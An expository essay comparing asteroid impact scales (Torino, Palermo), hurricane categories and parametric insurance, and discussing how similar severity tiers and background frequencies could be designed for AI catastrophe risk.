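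On the Torino scale, impacts below one megaton are always Level 0, however likely they are. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 released about half a megaton, damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people. If astronomers had seen it coming, they would have rated it Level 0.

The level also doesn't depend on when in the next 100 years an impact would happen, so an impact 90 days away gets the same level as one 90 years away. Impacts more than 100 years away get no level. The descriptions of the levels partly make up for this. Under the descriptions of Levels 3 and 4, for example, an object merits attention from the public and officials only if the encounter is less than a decade away.

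Chesley and colleagues list several of these problems but do not want the Torino scale changed. They think the simplifications that make it awkward for specialists also make it better for the public.

### New words for the same numbers

The 1999 Torino scale described Level 1 as "events meriting careful monitoring". In *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl, 2005), Binzel says that astronomers took this to mean they should keep tracking the object, while the public thought scientists were worried. In the summer of 2002, a reporter found NASA's calculations for asteroid 2002 NT7, then at Level 1, and spread the story that it was on course to hit the Earth on 1 February 2019. New observations ruled out the collision within days.

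Binzel and his colleagues published new wording for the Torino scale in late 2004. Level 1 became "a routine discovery" that poses no unusual danger. Levels 2 to 4 changed from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". The new text also states that further observations will very probably bring the object down to Level 0. The calculations behind the levels did not change, as MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* reports.

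Binzel drew on criticism of another colour-coded scale, the US Department of Homeland Security's terrorism alerts, for telling people neither what to do nor when to worry. Some astronomers had wanted to say nothing in public until they had more data. The International Astronomical Union's working group decided instead to publish results after a few days of checking, and accepted that reporters would call each withdrawn warning a mistake. Other critics, cited in *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, thought asteroid risks were too remote and complicated to convey with simple numbers and colours.

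The rewording kept the thresholds and changed only the advice attached to them. Designers of an AI scale could likewise set the thresholds first and then write separate text for the public, officials and engineers, who need to know different things about the same level.

### The Palermo formula

Chesley and colleagues proposed the Palermo scale for specialists, who have to sort through large numbers of possible impacts that nearly all sit at Torino Level 0. They first presented it at a conference in Palermo in 2001. The Palermo value of a possible impact is

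P = log₁₀( p / (f × T) )

Here p is the probability of the impact and T is the number of years until it would happen. The background frequency, f, is the long-run number of impacts per year that release at least as much energy. For an energy of E megatons, it is

f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

Multiplying f by T gives the expected number of impacts at least as large, from all asteroids and comets, before the date in question. A Palermo value of 0 means that this one asteroid poses as much risk as all the rest combined over that period. A value of +1 means ten times as much risk, and −2 means a hundredth as much.

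Chesley and colleagues justify the formula by energy, from which it can also be derived. They divide the expected energy of the particular impact, p × E, by the energy that impacts of similar size deliver in an average year, calculated from the background formula and multiplied by T. This gives p / (κ × f × T), where κ depends only on how wide a range of sizes counts as "similar". If the range runs from about half the energy to about double it (a factor of 1.865 each way), κ equals 1 and the result is the Palermo ratio. The ratio can therefore be read as comparing either the chance of this impact with the chance of any impact at least as large, or this impact's expected energy with that of similar impacts.

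The constants in the background formula come from a curve fitted to impact frequencies that Chapman and Morrison published in 1994. Those frequencies are based largely on craters on the Moon. Chesley and colleagues considered counting only undiscovered asteroids, but decided against it because that number falls as astronomers find more asteroids, which would make it an unstable reference.

Each range of Palermo values has a suggested level of attention. The public should hear about values above 0, which may justify concern. Values between −2 and 0 are of moderate public interest, those between −5 and −3 matter to professionals who plan observations, and lower values are mostly of academic interest.

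Unlike a Torino level, a Palermo value depends on the date. It rises by 0.3 each time the number of years until the possible impact halves, even if astronomers learn nothing new. It can also be low for an enormous impact. Chesley and colleagues apply the formula to Eros, a large asteroid that might have a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth about a million years from now. The expected energy is 160 megatons, more than in any other case they list, but the Palermo value is −3.9 because so many other impacts will happen first.

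### How often each level occurs

The official descriptions of Torino Levels 8, 9 and 10 include how often such impacts happen, which makes them a published example of frequencies attached to severity tiers. The last column below applies the Palermo background formula to the lowest energy in each level:

| Torino level | Interval given by CNEOS | Return period for that energy or more |
|---|---|---|
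| 8, local destruction | 50 to several thousand years | 33 years |
| 9, regional devastation | 10,000 to 100,000 years | 1,300 years |
| 10, global catastrophe | 100,000 years or more | 330,000 years |

The top and bottom rows agree fairly well. At Level 9 the formula gives a frequency at least seven times higher than the official description. Binzel used a different impact frequency curve when he designed the Torino scale, which may explain some of the gap.

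These intervals describe impacts, because Levels 8 to 10 apply only to collisions that are certain to happen. Frequencies at the lower levels count only warnings. About 60 asteroids have reached Level 1 since 1999 without going higher, or two to three a year, and all of them later dropped to 0, according to the European Space Agency's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025). Astronomers expect more of these warnings soon, because NASA's planned NEO Surveyor space telescope and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory should discover about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes have. The number of asteroids on course for the Earth will stay the same.

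A count of AI warnings could likewise rise in a year when the danger falls, simply because developers and governments test more models.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4 from Level 1 to Level 3 to Level 0

A survey telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. Three groups independently calculate impact probabilities: CNEOS in California, and ESA's coordination centre and NEODyS in Italy. Their first estimates for a collision on 22 December 2032 were all around 0.05% and within 20% of each other. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a NASA review, describes how ESA and NEODyS put the asteroid at Torino Level 1 while CNEOS put it at Level 0. The boundary between these levels for an impact of this size is 0.054%, so a small difference in the estimates led to different ratings. CNEOS moved to Level 1 on 29 December.

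In the third week of January, CNEOS estimated the probability of impact at 0.5%, NEODyS at 0.89% and ESA at 0.99%. At 1% the asteroid would reach Level 3, and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, would have to issue a formal warning. Staff from the three centres met on 22 and 23 January to compare their data. They agreed that small differences were acceptable but that "1% should be crossed at the same time" (Farnocchia, 2025, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*). All three crossed it on 27 January. This spared the public a second pair of conflicting levels, but the published date of Level 3 depended partly on coordination between the centres.

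The asteroid was never rated Level 2, because the grid has no Level 2 for impacts under 100 megatons. An asteroid of this size can only be rated 0, 1, 3 or 8.

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued its warning about asteroid 2024 YR4 on 29 January 2025, its first outside an exercise. The impact probability peaked on 18 February at 3.1% by CNEOS's estimate, 2.8% by ESA's and 2.3% by NEODyS's. The next day, observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved ESA's estimate, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. By 24 February all three centres put the probability at 0.004%, as IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) records, and the asteroid was back at Level 0 on the Torino scale.

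The estimated chance of a collision often rises and then suddenly falls in such cases. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 100 times as wide as the Earth, and that the Earth lies on that line. If every point is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1%. When better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance is 1 in 32, or 3.1%. When the line shrinks further and no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

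If the estimates are sound, at most about 32% of asteroids with a 1% chance of hitting the Earth should ever reach 3.1%. This is because 3.1% of those that reach it must go on to hit, and those hits cannot exceed 1% of the original group. ESA (2025) called the rising probability "an expected result" of better data. That is true of small rises, but people who heard that the increase was routine were reassured slightly too much.

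### The Palermo value at the peak

In January, astronomers estimated that 2024 YR4 was about 56 metres across. Chesley and colleagues recommend assuming a density of 2.6 grams per cubic centimetre when an asteroid's density has not been measured, which gives 2024 YR4 a mass of about 240 million kilograms. At an impact speed of 17 kilometres per second, its energy would be about 8 megatons.

The background frequency for 8 megatons is 0.03 × 8^(−0.8) = 0.0057 per year, or one impact every 176 years. From 18 February 2025 to 22 December 2032 is 7.84 years, so the expected number of background impacts is 0.0057 × 7.84 = 0.045. With CNEOS's probability of 3.1%, the Palermo value is

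P = log₁₀(0.031 / 0.045) = −0.16

ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025) gives a peak value of −0.20. The difference comes from ESA's own probability of 2.8%, which gives −0.20 in the same calculation. At that peak, 2024 YR4 posed about two-thirds as much risk as all other impacts of that size or larger over the same eight years.

The second decimal place means little, because astronomers knew only that the asteroid was 40 to 90 metres across. Impact energy rises with the cube of the diameter, so the possible energy ranged from 3 to 34 megatons and the Palermo value from −0.50 to +0.35. Astronomers therefore could not tell whether the asteroid's risk was above or below the background risk. The Torino level was 3 across the whole range. A wide tier was better for a public warning because it did not depend on the asteroid's exact size.

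### Apophis and the order of threats

The asteroid Apophis has received the highest rating of any asteroid on both scales. It is about 335 metres across, and in late December 2004 its chance of hitting the Earth on 13 April 2029 reached 2.7%. It spent four days at Torino Level 4. Astronomers then found it in images from earlier that year, which ruled out the 2029 collision. Radar observations in March 2021 ruled out the remaining possible impacts, including one in 2068, according to ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026).

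ESA lists the highest Palermo value that each asteroid has reached. These are the top six:

| Asteroid | Highest Palermo value | Torino level | Year of possible impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apophis | +1.07 | 4 | 2029 |
| 2002 NT7 | +0.18 | 1 | 2019 |
| 1950 DA | +0.17 | Undefined | 2880 |
| 2024 YR4 | −0.20 | 3 | 2032 |
| 2004 VD17 | −0.23 | 2 | 2102 |
| 2011 SM68 | −0.29 | 1 | 2016 |

Apophis and 2024 YR4 are only one Torino level apart, but the relative risk from Apophis was about 19 times higher, even though its impact probability was slightly lower and its possible impact date was further off. The difference comes from Apophis's greater impact energy, which is about 1,300 megatons when calculated from its Palermo value of +1.07, or some 160 times that of 2024 YR4. Impacts that large are much rarer, so the background risk used for comparison is lower.

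The two scales also rank threats differently. Asteroid 2002 NT7, the subject of the 2002 press scare, was only at Level 1, yet it has a higher Palermo value than 2024 YR4 at Level 3. The reporter who spread that story was wrong about the collision, but specialists also found the asteroid unusual. Neither ranking is the correct one, because Torino puts more weight on probability, while Palermo measures how unusual a threat is for its size and date.

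### A disputed background frequency

The Palermo formula implies that an asteroid as energetic as 2024 YR4 hits the Earth every 176 years, and ESA expects one "every few centuries". Farnocchia, who calculates orbits at CNEOS, estimates that impacts of this size happen about every 5,000 years on average. With that figure, the background frequency is 0.0002 per year and the peak Palermo value is log₁₀(0.031 / (0.0002 × 7.84)) = +1.30. Changing only the background frequency therefore raises the asteroid's calculated risk from just below the background to about 20 times the background, and its Palermo value above the published record for Apophis.

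Farnocchia also uses his figure to calculate how often such a warning should appear. If an impact happens every 5,000 years and one in a hundred 1% threats leads to an impact, such a threat should appear every 50 years. At one impact every 176 years, it should appear about every two years. Astronomers have seen one asteroid at Level 3 since 1999, which seems to favour the longer interval, though they could have missed many others, since ESA estimates that fewer than 20,000 of roughly half a million asteroids in this size range have been found.

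Specialists' estimates of the background frequency of asteroid impacts differ by a factor of 28, even though this frequency is about as easy to estimate as any could be. The rate hardly changes from one century to the next, and the Moon preserves a long record of impacts.

### Torino scales for AI

In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) adapted the Torino scale to dangers that could kill a large share or all of humanity. Each of their six colours, from white to purple, stands for a range of probabilities over the next 100 years. They rate asteroids green; natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming yellow; full-scale nuclear war, synthetic biology and nanotechnology orange; and AI red, one step below purple.

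Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. In a post introducing the paper, Turchin and Denkenberger say that when a risk's probability is unknown, experts should choose its colour based on how much prevention it requires. They argue that the right amount often depends little on the exact probability. For example, a government might want the same safety research whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 20%.

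The argument is reasonable for choosing a policy, but it makes the colours hard to compare, because asteroids are rated green for their probability and AI is rated red as a recommendation. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety would learn from the colour only that experts think it should spend a lot. Two experts who agree on the danger could also choose different colours because they disagree about what prevention can achieve, so readers cannot work out an exceedance frequency from the colour.

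A reader of the post also pointed out that a single colour for "global warming" covers two different risks, because some warming is very likely this century and runaway warming is much less likely. Turchin agreed that there are two types. "AI" covers an even wider range of outcomes, from a failed power grid to human extinction. A catastrophe model avoids this problem by giving each event its own row.

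The physicist Tommaso Dorigo's proposal, on the website Science 2.0, stays closer to the original. Like some formal AI risk assessments, it uses a grid of probability and severity. The grid has five bands of probability, from below 0.01% to above 50%, and three levels of severity: limited effects, major disruption of society, and threats to the existence of humanity. Dorigo applies it over several time horizons to seven threats, including stock-market disruption, the loss of trust in news, AI weapons and a misaligned superintelligence.

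Each combination gets an index from 0 to 10. Limited effects score 0 to 4 and major disruption scores 4 to 8, depending on likelihood. An existential threat scores 10 if its probability is above 0.01%, and 9 if the probability is lower. On the real Torino scale, 10 means a certain collision. An asteroid with a 0.01% chance of causing a global catastrophe would usually be at Level 2, or at Level 6 if it were as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs.

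For the most severe threats, then, Dorigo's index hardly depends on probability. That conflicts with his stated aim of drawing attention to the threats with the highest product of likelihood and severity. It may still be a sensible choice, since nobody knows whether the probability of an existential AI catastrophe is nearer 0.01% or 10%, and his index is the same for both. But new evidence within that range can't change the rating. Astronomers learned something from the rise of 2024 YR4 from Level 1 to Level 3, but a superintelligence rated 10 from the start can't rise any further.

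Dorigo calls his own inputs "totally arbitrary" and warns against using them to allocate resources. He offers his scale as a way to start a discussion, whereas he thinks the original Palermo scale has a clear purpose, which is to decide which asteroids should get telescope time. Chesley and colleagues created the Palermo scale because they found the Torino scale unsuited to that purpose.

### A background frequency for AI

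An AI version of the Palermo scale would divide the probability of a particular AI catastrophe by the expected number of events at least as severe over the same period. Severity could be measured in tiers instead of a unit like the megaton, and the background frequency would be how often events in that tier or a higher one occur. The result could still be read as the chance of this event compared with the chance of any event at least as severe, but not as a comparison of expected energy, because tiers cannot be multiplied by probabilities.

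Choosing what to count in the background is harder. The closest parallel to asteroids would be past AI catastrophes, but none have reached the highest tiers. A background frequency of zero makes the ratio infinite for any threat with a probability above zero, so the ratio cannot separate serious threats from far-fetched ones.

Using disasters from all causes as the background would give a usable Palermo value. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster killing at least a million people happens once every 20 years, and that a new AI system has a 1% chance of causing one within five years. The background is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 disasters, so the value is log₁₀(0.01 / 0.25) = −1.4. For a catastrophe that threatens civilisation, the analyst might use Torino Level 10 impacts as the background, at one per 100,000 years. A 1% chance over ten years then gives log₁₀(0.01 / 0.0001) = +2. Adding nuclear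 war and pandemics to the background would lower that value, perhaps by a lot, without making the AI system any safer, so a published value would need a list of what the background includes.

A third option is to take the background from a catastrophe model of AI risk and compare a new threat with the model's total frequency for its tier. This would help a regulator decide whether a newly discovered flaw stands out from the dangers already known. But the frequencies would come from expert judgement and would change as AI systems changed. If the background doubled, the value for an unchanged threat would fall by 0.3, so threats would look more ordinary as the world became more dangerous. Chesley and colleagues rejected a shifting background for asteroids, and AI modellers could do the same by fixing the background at its level in a particular year, much as economists state prices in the dollars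 of one year.

### Evidence that settles an orbit

When the estimated probability that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1%, Binzel said that "nature already has settled the question" (Felton, 2025, *Latest NASA Observations Make Asteroid 2024 YR4 The Most Dangerous*). The asteroid's orbit already determined whether it would hit. The percentage reflected astronomers' uncertainty, which each good observation reduced. Three teams using different methods reached the same answer within a month.

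Many AI threats, such as a model helping someone carry out an attack in 2030, depend on decisions that developers, attackers and governments have yet to make. A warning can change those decisions, since a developer may add safeguards after a high rating and an attacker may use the same rating to choose which model to try. An asteroid's orbit does not depend on what people believe about it, though space agencies could try to deflect the asteroid.

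The evidence about AI risks is also weaker than the evidence about asteroids. Astronomers can predict an orbit from measured positions because gravity is well understood, and a few more measurements make the prediction much more accurate. A safety test shows what an AI model did under the test conditions. Nobody has an equally reliable theory for predicting what the model will do with other tools, after further training, or when it can detect that it is being tested, so more testing may not reduce disagreement among experts.

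A possible asteroid impact also has a date. If the impact probability of 2024 YR4 had stayed at 3%, we would still have learned on 22 December 2032 whether it hit Earth. A dangerous AI capability has no such date, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. An analyst applying the Palermo formula to AI would therefore have to choose the period T. If the probability of harm grows more slowly than T, choosing a longer period gives a lower value.

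Astronomers cannot always settle an asteroid's orbit. Of 13 asteroids that Chesley and colleagues listed as unresolved at the start of 2002, nine were lost, meaning that nobody knew where to point a telescope to find them again. Some AI threats can be resolved, though. If a threat depends on one software flaw, engineers can fix the flaw and check that the attack no longer works. A scale could let raters return such a threat to 0, as astronomers do with asteroids. Ratings for unresolved threats would need a review date, because otherwise they would remain in force after the system, its safeguards and its users had changed.

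## Hurricane categories and damage

Hurricanes strike often enough to test how well a severity tier predicts harm. More than 200 have hit the mainland United States since 1901. By comparison, no asteroid rated above Torino Level 0 has hit the Earth, and only two nuclear accidents have reached Level 7.

Forecasters rate hurricanes from Category 1 to Category 5 on the Saffir-Simpson scale. Herbert Saffir, a consulting engineer, matched five ranges of wind speed to five levels of structural damage. Robert Simpson, who directed the US National Hurricane Center from 1967 to 1973, added the height of the storm surge, the sea water that a storm pushes ashore. The scale came into full use in 1975 with central air pressure as a third measure, according to AIR Worldwide, a catastrophe modelling company.

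Today only wind counts. The National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* gives these ranges:

| Category | Sustained wind (mph) | Expected damage to a well-built frame house |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74–95 | Some damage to roof, siding and gutters |
| 2 | 96–110 | Major roof and siding damage |
| 3 | 111–129 | Major damage, or loss of roof decking and gable ends |
| 4 | 130–156 | Loss of most of the roof structure, some outside walls, or both |
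| 5 | 157 or more | A high percentage of houses destroyed |

Sustained wind is the highest one-minute average wind speed anywhere in the storm, at 10 metres above the surface. Wind speed therefore defines each category, and the damage column lists the damage predicted for a standard house in that wind. A storm with 160 mph winds is Category 5 even if it crosses an empty beach. The category also doesn't account for the storm's size, forward speed or rainfall.

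### Surge and pressure leave the scale

The original scale assumed that wind, pressure and surge rise together, and often they don't. The height of a surge also depends on the storm's size and motion, the depth of the water near the shore and the shape of the coast. The table below takes four storms' wind categories and pressures from Landsea (2019), in *What is the complete list of continental U.S. landfalling hurricanes?*, and shows the category that each storm's pressure and surge would have earned under the 1975 ranges:

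| Storm | By wind | By pressure | By surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charley, 2004 | 4 | 4 (941 millibars) | 2 (6 to 7 feet) |
| Katrina, 2005 | 3 | 4 (920 millibars) | 5 (about 28 feet) |
| Ike, 2008 | 2 | 3 (950 millibars) | 4 or 5 (15 to 20 feet) |
| Sandy, 2012 | 1 | 4 (942 millibars) | 3 (about 9 feet in Manhattan) |

Whether Charley or Ike ranks as the more severe hurricane depends on the measure. NOAA (2010), the agency that runs the US weather service, used those two storms to explain why it was removing surge from the scale. The National Weather Service's *New Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale Is Implemented for the 2010 Hurricane Season* (2010) announced that the scale would no longer include surge ranges, pressure ranges or statements about flooding, "to help reduce confusion". Pressure had probably stopped affecting a storm's category earlier, since Christopher Landsea, the National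 Hurricane Center's science officer, told Claims Journal's *Hurricane Scale No Longer Has Storm Surge, Inland Flooding Estimates* (2010) that it had left the scale about a decade before.

INES also has several measures for one event, and its developers chose to use the highest result. Under that rule, Katrina would have been Category 5. NOAA instead kept only wind speed in its scale and moved the other measures to separate forecasts, which now give the expected depth of water above the ground at each place. It has also issued separate storm surge warnings since 2017. This makes the category easier to interpret, because a Category 3 storm always has winds of 111 to 129 mph, but people who hear only the category learn nothing about the water.

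### Deaths from water

Water caused about 90% of direct deaths between 1963 and 2012, according to *Fatalities in the United States from Atlantic Tropical Cyclones* (Rappaport, 2014). Storm surge caused about half of the deaths and rain flooding about a quarter, while wind caused fewer than one in ten. Katrina accounts for a large part of the surge deaths, so the split between surge and rain could be quite different over another 50 years. Wind's small share depends less on any single storm.

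Katrina killed well over a thousand people as a Category 3 hurricane. Many drowned in New Orleans after the levees failed, and meteorologists don't measure the strength of levees.

Sandy was technically no longer a hurricane when its centre reached New Jersey. It appears in Landsea's list as Category 1 because of its winds in New York. The storm was unusually wide and pushed the sea into Lower Manhattan and the New Jersey shore at high tide. Sandy caused about $65 billion in damage.

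Hurricane Harvey hit Texas in 2017 as a Category 4, but most of the harm came from flooding after it had become too weak for any category. It weakened to a tropical storm within about a day, then stalled and dropped up to 60 inches of rain around Houston and the towns to its east. Of the 68 people it killed directly, all but three died in freshwater floods.

The same could happen with an AI incident. If officials rate a cyberattack by the sophistication of the break-in, they will finish the rating before anyone knows whether the attackers stayed in the system for an hour or a year.

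### Landfalls per category

The National Hurricane Center's *Number of hurricanes by Saffir-Simpson Category to strike the mainland U.S* counts 213 landfalls in the 124 years from 1901 to 2024. Adding the counts from the top category down and dividing by 124 gives the exceedance frequencies:

| Category | Landfalls | Landfalls at this category or above | Exceedance frequency per year | Return period (years) |
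|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 213 | 1.72 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 55 | 127 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 43 | 72 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 25 | 29 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.032 | 31 |

This is the kind of output that an AI catastrophe model with tiers would produce, and here it comes from real events.

The bottom row is based on four storms: the Labor Day hurricane of 1935, Camille in 1969, Andrew in 1992 and Michael in 2018. If Category 5 landfalls occur independently at a constant rate, four events in 124 years give a 95% confidence interval of one every 12 years to one every 114 years. For Category 4 and above, with 29 events, the same calculation gives an interval of one every three years to one every six.

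The count of four also depends on judgement. Forecasters first rated both Andrew and Michael as Category 4. After reviewing the measurements, specialists raised Andrew to Category 5 ten years later and Michael six months later. NOAA's *Most Intense (3, 4, 5) Continental United States Hurricanes* (2024) puts Michael's winds at 140 knots, and Category 5 starts at 137. Landsea's list rounds modern wind speeds to the nearest five knots, so one step down would make Michael a Category 4 and lengthen the return period from 31 years to 41. Six other landfalls since 1901 had estimated winds of 130 knots. If all six were really two steps (10 knots) stronger, there would be ten Category 5 landfalls, or one every 12 years.

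A longer record would not help much. The center's table goes back to 1851 and has no Category 5 landfalls before 1901, but the center warns that the early figures are too low. Much of the coast was thinly settled, so a small, violent storm could come ashore without anyone measuring it. Even with complete records, there would be a 20% chance of no Category 5 landfall in 50 years at the modern rate.

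A modeller also could not have worked out the top frequency from the lower ones. Going up the scale, each exceedance frequency is smaller than the last by a factor of 1.7, then 1.8, then 2.5, then 7.3. Someone who had only the first four rows and assumed another drop of 2.5 would have predicted a Category 5 landfall every 11 years. The most severe hurricanes appear to be rarer than the trend suggests, whereas the worry with nuclear accidents was the opposite.

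Hurricanes seem to come in active and quiet periods, so a long-run average can be a poor guide to the next decade. Seven hurricanes of Category 3 or above struck in 2004 and 2005, and then none struck for nearly 12 years. If the rate were a constant 0.58 a year, the chance of a gap that long somewhere in the record would be about 7%, and the chance of seven in two consecutive seasons would be even lower.

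These frequencies are for the whole coast. Landsea reports elsewhere that 40% of all US hurricanes hit Florida and that 88% of major hurricane strikes (Category 3 or above) have hit Florida or Texas. Three of the four Category 5 storms came ashore in Florida. Homeowners who relied on the national figure would greatly overestimate their risk in Maine and greatly underestimate it in Miami.

### Damage and wind speed

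To compare storms from different decades, economists "normalize" the losses by estimating what each storm would cost if it struck the same place with the prices, wealth and population of a later year. *Normalized Hurricane Damages in the United States* (Pielke and Landsea, 1998) did this for storms from 1925 to 1995. It gave a median loss for each category and a rounded index of relative damage, with Category 1 set to 1.

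Nordhaus (2010), in *The Economics of Hurricanes and Implications of Global Warming*, looked at wind speed directly and found that damage rises with roughly its ninth power. Researchers had often assumed the third power, since that is how the energy in the wind grows. Under the ninth power, doubling the wind speed multiplies the damage by 2⁹, or 512. The last column applies his rule to the lowest wind speed in each category:

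| Category | Median normalized loss ($ million, 1995) | Relative damage index | Relative damage from the ninth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 336 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,412 | 50 | 38 |
| 4 | 8,224 | 250 | 160 |
| 5 | 5,973 | 500 | 870 |

The two approaches agree fairly well up to Category 4. On average, then, wind is a good guide to damage, and damage rises much faster than the category number. The steps between categories are also uneven, which is another reason not to average them. According to the index, damage increases tenfold from Category 1 to Category 2 but only doubles from Category 4 to Category 5.

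Combining the tables of landfalls and damage by category gives something like an average annual loss. Multiplying each category's landfalls by its damage index suggests that Category 4 storms cause about 57% of hurricane damage, although they are only 12% of landfalls. Category 1 storms are 40% of landfalls and cause under 1% of the damage. A scale for AI catastrophes could support the same calculation if its designers assigned a typical loss to each tier.

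After adjusting for inflation, Hurricane Sandy cost more than a thousand times as much as the median Category 1 storm. One such storm costs more than all the ordinary storms in its category combined, so the typical loss is a poor guide to the total.

The Category 5 row in the loss table is also odd, since its median is lower than Category 4's. Only two storms from those years counted as Category 5 when the paper came out, and neither hit a large city. The Labor Day hurricane struck the Florida Keys, and Camille struck the Mississippi coast. *Normalized hurricane damage in the continental United States 1900–2017* (Weinkle, Landsea and colleagues, 2018) similarly has no Category 5 storm among the three costliest in its main estimates. The Great Miami hurricane of 1926, a Category 4 storm, ranks first and would have caused about $236 billion of damage if it had struck in 2018. The Galveston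 hurricane of 1900 (Category 4) and Katrina (Category 3) come next.

Damage can differ more than a thousandfold between hurricanes of the same category. Hurricane Bret came ashore in 1999 as a Category 3, like Katrina, but it hit a Texas county that was mostly ranch land, with a few hundred residents. It did well under $100 million of damage, while Katrina did about $125 billion.

Damage varies within a category partly because each category covers a range of wind speeds. By the ninth-power rule, a storm at the top of Category 4 does about five times as much damage as one at the bottom. But storms with the same wind speed can also do very different amounts of damage. Charley (2004) and Ian (2022) came ashore at nearly the same point in south-west Florida, and NOAA lists both with winds of 130 knots and a central pressure of 941 millibars. They differed in size, with Charley's strongest winds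 5 nautical miles from its centre and Ian's 20. Charley's surge reached 6 to 7 feet, and Ian's reached 10 to 15 feet at Fort Myers Beach. Charley cost about $16 billion, or $25 billion in 2022 prices, and Ian about $113 billion.

Some of that gap is due to homes built there in the meantime, though it is hard to say how much. Neither a hurricane's size nor new construction affects its category.

### A proposed Category 6

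Like INES Level 7, Category 5 has no upper limit. In *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale in a warming world*, Wehner and Kossin (2024) considered a hypothetical Category 6 starting at 192 mph. Five storms would have qualified, all since 2013: Haiyan, Patricia, Meranti, Goni and Surigae. Patricia formed in the eastern Pacific and the others in the western Pacific. Wehner and Kossin expect more such storms as the oceans warm, and argue that an open-ended top category increasingly understates the danger.

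Michael Brennan, the director of the National Hurricane Center, replied that Category 5 already describes catastrophic wind damage, so it isn't clear that anyone needs another category. He also said the center was trying to shift attention from the category to individual hazards such as surge and rain. Simpson had similarly argued in the 1990s that winds in the Category 5 range would wreck a building however well engineers had designed it, so there was no further level of damage to distinguish.

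The disagreement depends on what the top tier is for. If its purpose is to tell residents to leave, Brennan is surely right, since nobody should stay for a Category 5 storm hoping that it isn't a 6. But a modeller needs to estimate damage, and the ninth-power rule implies six times as much at 192 mph as at 157 mph. That is probably too high, because the damage ratio for a house can't exceed 100%. Stronger winds would still cause some extra damage, because they would reach 100% over a wider area and destroy sturdier buildings.

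A new Category 6 would also start with no US landfalls on record. The strongest US landfall, the 1935 Labor Day hurricane, had winds of 184 mph, which is below the new category's threshold. We can infer only that the return period is probably longer than about 41 years, because a 41-year return period would give only a 5% chance of seeing no Category 6 landfalls in the 124-year record. The case for dividing the top tier is stronger for AI than for hurricanes, because a tier that starts at 50 deaths and has no upper limit would also include human extinction, and governments would prepare for those two outcomes very differently.

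### Insurance that pays on storm intensity

Parametric hurricane insurance pays according to the strength of the storm, not the measured loss. The contract names a physical quantity and a threshold, and the insurer owes the money once an independent agent confirms that a storm has crossed that threshold. Nobody has to inspect damaged buildings, so a government can have cash within weeks. The drawback is basis risk, the risk that the payment won't match the loss. The policyholder may suffer a large loss and get nothing, or get paid after a small one.

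Jamaica has seen both a missed payout and a full one. In 2024 the World Bank issued a $150 million catastrophe bond for Jamaica. Investors put up the money and earned interest on it, but agreed to lose some or all of it to Jamaica if a strong enough hurricane struck. Payouts depended on a storm's central pressure within set areas around the island. Central pressure is one of the measures NOAA removed from the public scale, but it suits a contract because aircraft can measure it directly, whereas forecasters have to estimate a storm's highest wind.

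Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024 as a Category 4 storm, tearing off roofs and ruining crops. Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing because the storm's air pressure in the relevant areas was not low enough to trigger a payout.

Hurricane Melissa struck on 28 October 2025 with winds of about 185 mph and a central pressure of about 892 millibars, matching the Labor Day hurricane. This time Jamaica received the full $150 million. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank put the physical damage at $8.8 billion, so the bond covered under 2% of it. Jamaica had chosen to buy only $150 million of cover and had other sources of emergency money, so the shortfall was not basis risk in the strict sense. Beryl is an actual example of basis risk, because the bond worked as written but its threshold could not detect the kind of damage Beryl caused.

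An insurer could write a similar contract for AI that pays out when a model crosses some capability threshold, but its basis risk would be much worse. A hurricane with a pressure of 892 millibars always does great damage when it hits an inhabited island, while a highly capable model may do none for years.

### AI hazard levels

AI developers already grade their models much as forecasters grade storms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. The first element it lists is capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is one of the more recent policies. Each company sets its own thresholds, whereas hurricane forecasters use a shared set of categories.

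*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would replace them with a government scale. This US policy proposal, which names no author or organisation, says AI has "no common measuring stick". The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would jointly define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then check that each model's safeguards match its level.

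The proposal models its levels on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The nuclear categories sort facilities mainly by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm could spread if it escaped, with Category 1 the worst. Biosafety levels instead describe the precautions in a laboratory, from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Because the proposal is meant to cover both danger and safeguards, it would have to specify which one the number refers to. If "Level 3" can mean either a dangerous model or a well-guarded one, people will misread it.

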